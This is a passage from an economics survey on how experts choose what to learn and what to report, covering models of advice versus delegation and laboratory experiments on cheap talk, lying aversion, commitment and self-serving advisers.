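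He can remove this bias by choosing what to learn. If he learns ω, the best action for her, exactly and gets a noisy signal of η, the best action for him, with a noise variance of (1 − ρ²)/ρ, then r = 1. With ρ = 1/2, the noise variance is 1.5 and his estimate x of η is one third of the sum of ω and the noisy signal. If he reports x, her best action is x, which is also the action he wants, so he can report truthfully and she can follow his advice. Her expected loss is 1 − ρ, half what it is under delegation.

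### Why he would study her interests

The expert loses something by not learning his own ideal action exactly, so whether he accepts that loss depends on how much of that knowledge he could have passed on. Deimen and Szalay first solve the case in which the ideal actions have a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and fatter tails than the normal distribution. When r is 1 or less, the expert conveys a share 1/(2 − r) of the variance in x to the decision-maker. At ρ = 1/2, an expert who studied only his own ideal action would convey two thirds of the variance, and she would then discount what he told her by half. His expected loss would be 0.5, the same as if he made himself unbiased, so he is indifferent.

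This tie is specific to the Laplace distribution, and the result depends on the size of the tails. The table gives the expert's expected loss at ρ = 1/2.

| Distribution of the ideal actions | Share of x that two messages can convey | His loss if he learns only his own ideal | His loss if he makes himself unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 75% | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Laplace | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
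| Fatter tails than Laplace | 25% | At least 0.70 | 0.50 |

With a uniform distribution, even a crude report of whether x is positive or negative conveys most of what the expert knows. He gains little from being believed in detail, so he studies his own ideal action. With fat tails, large disagreements are more likely and crude reports convey little, so he prefers to be unbiased.

Advice is therefore better than delegation at every correlation when the tails are fatter than in the Laplace case. In the Laplace case, the expert is indifferent about what to learn, and advice is better at every correlation if he learns what suits the decision maker. If he learned only his own ideal action, advice would be better when the correlation ρ is below 2/3 and delegation would be better above that. With a uniform distribution the cutoff is 0.8. Deimen and Szalay suggest that fat tails are typical of financial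 returns, and of situations where a firm will either expand heavily in a new market or leave it completely.

Advice here gives the expert a reason to change what he learns about, rather than how much he learns, without any threat to ignore him. Deimen and Szalay assume that the players use the most informative equilibrium whatever he chooses to learn, because a chief executive may have to justify her actions to a board that knows what information she had. They conclude that advice would work badly if she couldn't see what he was studying, because he would then have no reason to study her interests. They argue that a firm can easily monitor which files an in-house consultant requests. Monitoring what an outside adviser reads would be harder.

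The timing of her choice also matters. Suppose the distribution is Laplace and she decides between advice and delegation only after seeing what the expert has studied. If ρ is above 2/3, she will delegate anyway, so he learns only his own ideal action. If it is below 2/3, he learns just enough about hers to make her willing to delegate, which requires r = 2/3. At ρ = 1/2, her expected loss is 0.75, compared with 0.5 if she had committed to taking advice and 1 if she had committed to delegating. His loss is 0.25, half what it would be as an adviser. She never asks for advice in this equilibrium, but because she could, he takes some account of her interests.

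### Several decisions and several advisers

A firm usually has more than one decision to allocate, and the same facts may matter for all of them. *Authority and Specialization under Informational Interdependence* (Habermacher, 2022) studies a headquarters that must choose the designs of two products. Both designs depend on two unknown attributes, such as consumer tastes or new technologies, and local managers can learn about each. Headquarters can keep both decisions, delegate one, or give them to two different managers. Each manager reports privately to whoever is in charge of a design.

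Suppose the best first design is 2/3 of the first attribute plus 1/3 of the second, and the best second design has these weights reversed. A manager has run one trial on the first attribute. As in the earlier model of trials, a success moves the estimate of that attribute from 1/3 to 2/3, so it raises the first design by 2/9 and the second by 1/9.

If this manager wants the first design to be 0.3 higher than headquarters does, but agrees about the second, headquarters can't trust him when it makes both decisions. By calling a failure a success, he would move the first design much closer to what he wants and the second only slightly further away. If headquarters gives the first design to someone else, a lie to headquarters can only spoil the second design, so he tells the truth. Headquarters then learns more about the decision it kept, which Habermacher calls an indirect gain from delegation.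 With one such manager, the gain is only about 0.003. It can justify delegation if there are enough managers like him and someone with a modest bias can take over the first design.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose the manager wants the first design 0.25 higher and the second 0.25 lower. He would lie to anyone in charge of only one design. If headquarters decides both, calling a failure a success would help him less on the first design than it would hurt him on the second, so he tells the truth. If enough managers would have their gains from lying on one design offset by losses on the other, headquarters should keep both decisions.

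Learning gives headquarters a further reason to keep control. A manager who wants precise designs and reports to a headquarters that decides both would pay up to 0.0154 for the trial if nobody else had run one. If he reported only to the person in charge of the first design, he would pay up to 0.0123, because he would ignore the value of his findings for the second. Habermacher shows that when headquarters doesn't know the managers' biases in advance, it should expect each design to draw on less information under delegation. He contrasts this with Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's well-known result that handing over authority motivates an agent to learn.

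Headquarters can also gain by limiting each manager to studying one attribute, even if studying the other would cost nothing. A manager who has studied both will sometimes find that they favor opposite decisions about a design, and will want to report only the result he likes. If he has studied only one, he can't choose which result to report, so he can report honestly even with a larger bias.

Habermacher cites several studies of multinationals in which subsidiaries with more control over products or management pass on more knowledge to their sister units. An indirect gain from delegation would produce this pattern, but it would also arise if headquarters gave more control to subsidiaries that already share what they know.

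## What experiments with people show

There appears to be no experiment in which advisers choose or buy information about the state and then send an unverifiable message about it. So nobody has directly tested whether people find a less informed expert easier to believe, or whether a decision-maker can make an expert work harder by watching him. Field data help little because outsiders can't observe an adviser's bias or his messages, as Cai and Wang (2003) note in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*. Several laboratory studies do test the assumptions behind the learning models.

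### What informed experts reveal

Cai and Wang had students at UCLA play a version of the Crawford–Sobel game. The state θ is 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, with equal chances. The expert sees θ and sends a number to the decision-maker, who picks an action y from 1 to 9. The decision-maker earns 110 − 10|y − θ|^1.4 points, and the expert earns the same with θ + b in place of θ, where b is the expert's bias. No two subjects met more than once. Because the states are 2 apart, honesty is an equilibrium for any bias up to 1.

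The table compares the most informative equilibrium with what happened in 1,110 plays. The correlations show how closely messages and actions followed the state.

| Bias | States the expert can credibly separate | State and message: predicted, observed | State and action: predicted, observed | Decision-maker's points: predicted, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All five | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.88 | 110, 102 |
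| 1.2 | 1–3 from 5–9 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.83 | 95, 94 |
| 2 | 1 from the rest | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.62 | 87, 84 |
| 4 | None | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.21 | 72, 66 |

Advice got worse as the bias grew, which is Crawford and Sobel's main prediction and what John Dickhaut, Kevin McCabe and Arijit Mukherji had found in 1995. But at biases of 1.2 and above, the messages conveyed more about the state than they would in any equilibrium. In *Cheap Talk Games* (2016), Hsieh and Wang found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese subjects.

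The decision-makers did not benefit from the extra information. When the expert's bias was 4, they earned 66 points because they trusted the messages too much. They would have earned 72 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. The experts earned 37 points instead of the predicted 29. When an expert with this bias said "5", in 44% of cases the state was 1, and in 29% it was 5. An expert who sees 1 wants the action 5, so many experts were naming the action they wanted, while others told the truth. Cai and Wang could classify about three quarters of their subjects by how far ahead they thought. Some experts were honest, some expected to be believed and lied accordingly, and some decision-makers expected that lie and subtracted the bias from what they heard.

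The value of coarse learning depends on a sharp limit. With a bias of 1/20, the expert reported ten intervals honestly but not eleven. In Cai and Wang's game, raising the bias from 0.5 to 1.2 crosses the same kind of limit, but the correlation between state and message fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. This suggests that real advice deteriorates gradually as bias grows, though there were only 70 plays at each of these two biases.

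Cai and Wang also ran sessions in which experts saw only a noisy signal of the state, and the results hardly changed. They were testing whether people were simply deferring to an expert, so they did not look for a level of ignorance that would make lying unattractive.

Their game would suit such a test. Suppose the bias is 2 and the expert learns only whether the state is at most 3. Honest reports lead to the actions 2 and 7. An expert who knows only that the state is 1 or 3 would do worse by claiming that it is higher, because 7 is too far above the action he wants if the state is 1. The decision-maker would earn 95 points, compared with 87 in the best equilibrium with a fully informed expert and the 84 that subjects actually earned. The expert would also earn more, 79 points instead of 72.

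### Aversion to lying

Some of the extra honesty may come from a dislike of lying. In *Sender-Receiver Games with Endogenous Ex-Post Information Acquisition*, Poulsen and Zevallos-Porles (2019) paired 324 students at the University of East Anglia. One option paid £10 to each player, and the other paid £14 to the expert and £6 to the decision-maker. Only the expert knew the payoffs, and he sent the decision-maker a message about which option would earn her more. Between 23% and 33% of experts lied, depending on the treatment. At least 80% of decision-makers followed the message, and most experts expected them to, so most experts gave up £4 to be honest.

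The treatments differed in whether the decision-maker would discover a lie. In one she never did, in another she always did, and in the other two she could choose to find out, either for free or for £1. The share of liars did not differ significantly between treatments, but with about 40 pairs in each, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. This is the closest the evidence comes to testing the prediction that an expert behaves differently when observed. However, the decision-maker could observe only whether the expert had lied, whereas in the model of Argenziano and colleagues she observes how much he has learned.

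In other settings, people were less honest. Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2016), in *Can there be a market for cheap-talk information?*, found that subjects gave poor information even when it earned them nothing, so the market for information collapsed. Those who deceived others tended to be envious or to care little about others' payoffs. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, had two experts with private preferences report at the same time. Both exaggerated, and they exaggerated more as the experiment went on, until communication broke down. Comparing experts may therefore fail to discipline them, although in the model of Atakan and colleagues the experts' preferences are known and identical.

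Aversion to lying would undo much of the case for coarse learning. Take the uniform state and squared losses again, and suppose that any lie costs the expert a fixed amount k. If the decision-maker trusts him, a lie that raises her action by D reduces his loss by

b² − (D − b)² = D(2b − D).

The expert's gain from lying is never more than b², which he gets when D = b. If k is at least b², lying never benefits him, however much he knows. With a bias of 1/20, a k of 0.0025 is enough. The decision-maker should then let him learn θ exactly, because limiting him to ten intervals would only reduce precision.

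Small lies may trouble people less than large ones. Suppose that claiming c when the state is θ lowers the expert's payoff by k(c − θ)², and that he can claim any number. He then exaggerates by b/k in every state, and the decision-maker subtracts b/k and learns θ. The subjects in Cai and Wang's experiment who subtracted the bias reasoned in much the same way. Kartik (2009) uses such penalties in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* to connect cheap talk with models in which experts can withhold information but can't lie.

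### Whether people can use commitment

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested how people use the power to bind themselves to a reporting rule, with 384 undergraduates at New York University who each played 25 rounds in a fixed role. Their game is close to the one between the prosecutor and the judge. A computer draws a ball from an urn with two blue balls and one red. The decision-maker earns $2 for guessing its color, and the expert earns $2 if she guesses red. Each round goes as follows:

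1. The expert publicly chooses a rule for what he will say about each color.
2. He sees the ball and can secretly change what he will say.
3. The message follows the public rule with probability ρ and otherwise follows the secret change.
4. The decision-maker hears the message and guesses.

A selfish expert always says "red" when he can change the message. Even if the public rule is fully honest, "red" is then true with probability 1/(1 + 2(1 − ρ)), which is at least one half only when ρ is at least 1/2. His messages should therefore be worthless when ρ is below 1/2, but above that he should be able to get a guess of red two thirds of the time. Beliefs would be the same if a share ρ of experts always told the truth and the rest always said "red", so widespread honesty can partly replace commitment.

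In half of the treatments, the expert could only name the ball's true color or send a blank message. Commitment should then reduce the information he gives. If he cannot commit, the decision-maker takes a blank message to mean blue, so he always reports a red ball. Commitment lets the expert promise never to confirm red, which makes a blank message persuasive.

Experts understood what the public rule was for. When ρ was 0.8 and lying was possible, a rational decision-maker's guesses would have had a correlation of 0.43 with the ball under the experts' public rules, but only 0.02 under their secret changes. Few experts stayed honest once they could lie unseen. The next table gives the correlations for whole treatments, from early results that Fréchette and colleagues presented in 2017. Its observed figures also assume a rational decision-maker.

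| Chance that the public rule applies | Lying possible: predicted, observed | Lying impossible: predicted, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.50, 0.33 | 0.57, 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.34 | 0.50, 0.78 |

Commitment changed how much information experts conveyed in the predicted directions, but by less than predicted. When the public rule always applied, experts should have conveyed the same amount whether or not they could lie, but they conveyed more than twice as much when they couldn't. Aversion to lying can't explain the shortfall, since it would have made the messages more informative. Fréchette and colleagues suggest that some experts are "commitment blind" and choose their public rule as if they had no power to commit. When lying was impossible and the rule always applied, about half of the choices resembled the predicted strategy of hiding red. In another third,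 experts confirmed red and hid blue, which makes sense only for an expert who can't commit.

The predicted strategies also leave no margin for error. When lying was possible and the public rule always applied, experts said "red" for 74% of red balls and 44% of blue ones. A report of "red" was therefore true 46% of the time, just too rarely to persuade a rational listener. The prosecutor's best investigation and the founder's best study bring the decision-maker exactly to the point where she would change her mind, and real experts might easily miss that point. Experts may do better when the task is easier. Fréchette and colleagues cite an experiment by Nguyen (2017) in which experts chose from a short menu of rules, and a large fraction chose optimally.

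None of these treatments matches the game Lyu and Suen analyze, in which the expert commits to a study but not to reporting its result. In the experiment, the public rule determined the message itself, and an expert who could change the message always knew the color of the ball. The value of choosing a study in public therefore remains untested.

The treatments without lying are relevant to how people interpret silence. Fréchette and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Jin and others, decision-makers were not suspicious enough of silence, and experts took advantage by saying less. Field studies of restaurant hygiene grades and food labels also found that businesses did not disclose everything, even though customers should take silence as bad news.

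### Advisers who choose how to look at the evidence

The experiments that come closest to including a learning stage vary the order in which advisers receive information. In *Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020), advisers recommended one of two investments and earned a commission that depended on which one they recommended. Those who learned about the commission before evaluating the investments gave more biased advice than those who learned about it afterwards.

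In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) let advisers choose whether to learn which of two products carried a commission before or after seeing evidence of quality. More than 9,000 people took part online as advisers. Product A paid the client $2 with probability 0.6. Product B paid $2 with probability 0.8 or 0.4, with equal chance. The adviser saw the result of one draw from B and earned $0.15 for recommending the product with the commission. A is worth $1.20 to the client on average, while B is worth $1.00 after a draw of $0 and $1.33 after a draw of $2. The client saw only the recommendation, and 84% of clients followed it.

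In a preliminary experiment, 299 advisers could not choose whether to see the draw or the commission first. When the two pointed to different products, 79% of those who saw the commission first recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62% of those who saw the draw first. Selfish advisers would always have recommended that product in either order, since both groups had seen the draw and the commission before they gave advice.

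When the choice was free, 55% of the general sample asked to see the commission before the evidence, as did 45% of 712 people who said they worked in finance, insurance or law. When seeing the commission first cost advisers $0.05, a third of the commission, 41% paid. When seeing the evidence first cost the same amount, 30% paid. The experimenters granted only three quarters of the requests, which let them separate the effect of the order from differences between the people who chose each order. Among advisers who got the order they wanted, those who saw the commission first recommended the product that paid it about 20 percentage points more often than those who saw the evidence first. There was no difference among advisers who got the opposite order.

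The advisers also reported what they believed about product B. A draw of $0 should have raised their probability that B was the bad version from 50% to 75%. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia estimate people's response to evidence as a fraction of the correct response. The average was 0.38 when the evidence agreed with the commission and 0.31 when it didn't. At those rates, a $0 draw would raise the probability only to 60% or 58%, respectively.

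They explain this by treating the adviser as two selves. An earlier self sees the evidence and may suppress it, and a later self makes the recommendation and feels guilty if she knows it is bad for the client. The later self knows she sometimes misses evidence, so she can blame a gap in her memory on inattention as long as the earlier self doesn't suppress too much. The prosecutor's false positives work similarly.

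For example, suppose that the evidence conflicts with the commission half the time, that the commission is worth 0.6 to the adviser, and that her guilt from knowingly giving bad advice is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose also that she takes in the evidence 80% of the time if she sees it before learning her commission, but only 50% of the time if she sees it afterwards. The earlier self can then suppress up to one in eight conflicting results if she saw the evidence first, and up to one in two if she learned her commission first, before the later self has reason to hesitate. When the evidence conflicts with the commission, she recommends the product that pays her 72% of the time if she saw the evidence first and 90% of the time if she learned her commission first.

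The models assume that an expert interprets what he learns correctly and may then misreport it. But an adviser who has talked herself out of the evidence can honestly report what she believes and still give bad advice. A client can correct for a known exaggeration, but not recover evidence that the adviser has put out of her mind. As with the coarse experiment, it may help to limit what the adviser learns, but here she should be kept from learning her own incentive. Some advisers seem to understand this. Of those who had asked to see the evidence first, 55% chose in a later task not to learn their commission until after they had given their advice, compared with 31% of the others. The clients never saw these choices, so the experiment can't show whether they would have trusted such an adviser more.

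### Predictions without a test

Pei's result that an expert passes on everything he pays to learn assumes that he never pays for detail he will not use. Experiments give reasons to doubt this. When the commission was only $0.01, 13% of Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's advisers still paid $0.05 to see the commission before the evidence, although they would have seen it anyway. In Poulsen and Zevallos-Porles's experiment, 23% of decision-makers paid £1 to find out whether the expert had lied, after they had made their choice. They may have been curious, or wanted to thank or scold him in a message. Advisers with similar motives could buy information and then keep some of it to themselves. To test this, experimenters could sell advisers finer and coarser reports in private and see whether those who bought the finer ones used the extra detail.

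No experiment has tested whether a decision-maker can get an expert to do more work by threatening to ignore him. Cai and Wang's results make this threat hard to believe. Their decision-makers lost points by listening to experts who were so biased that they should have been ignored, and an expert who has done a little honest work would be even harder to ignore.
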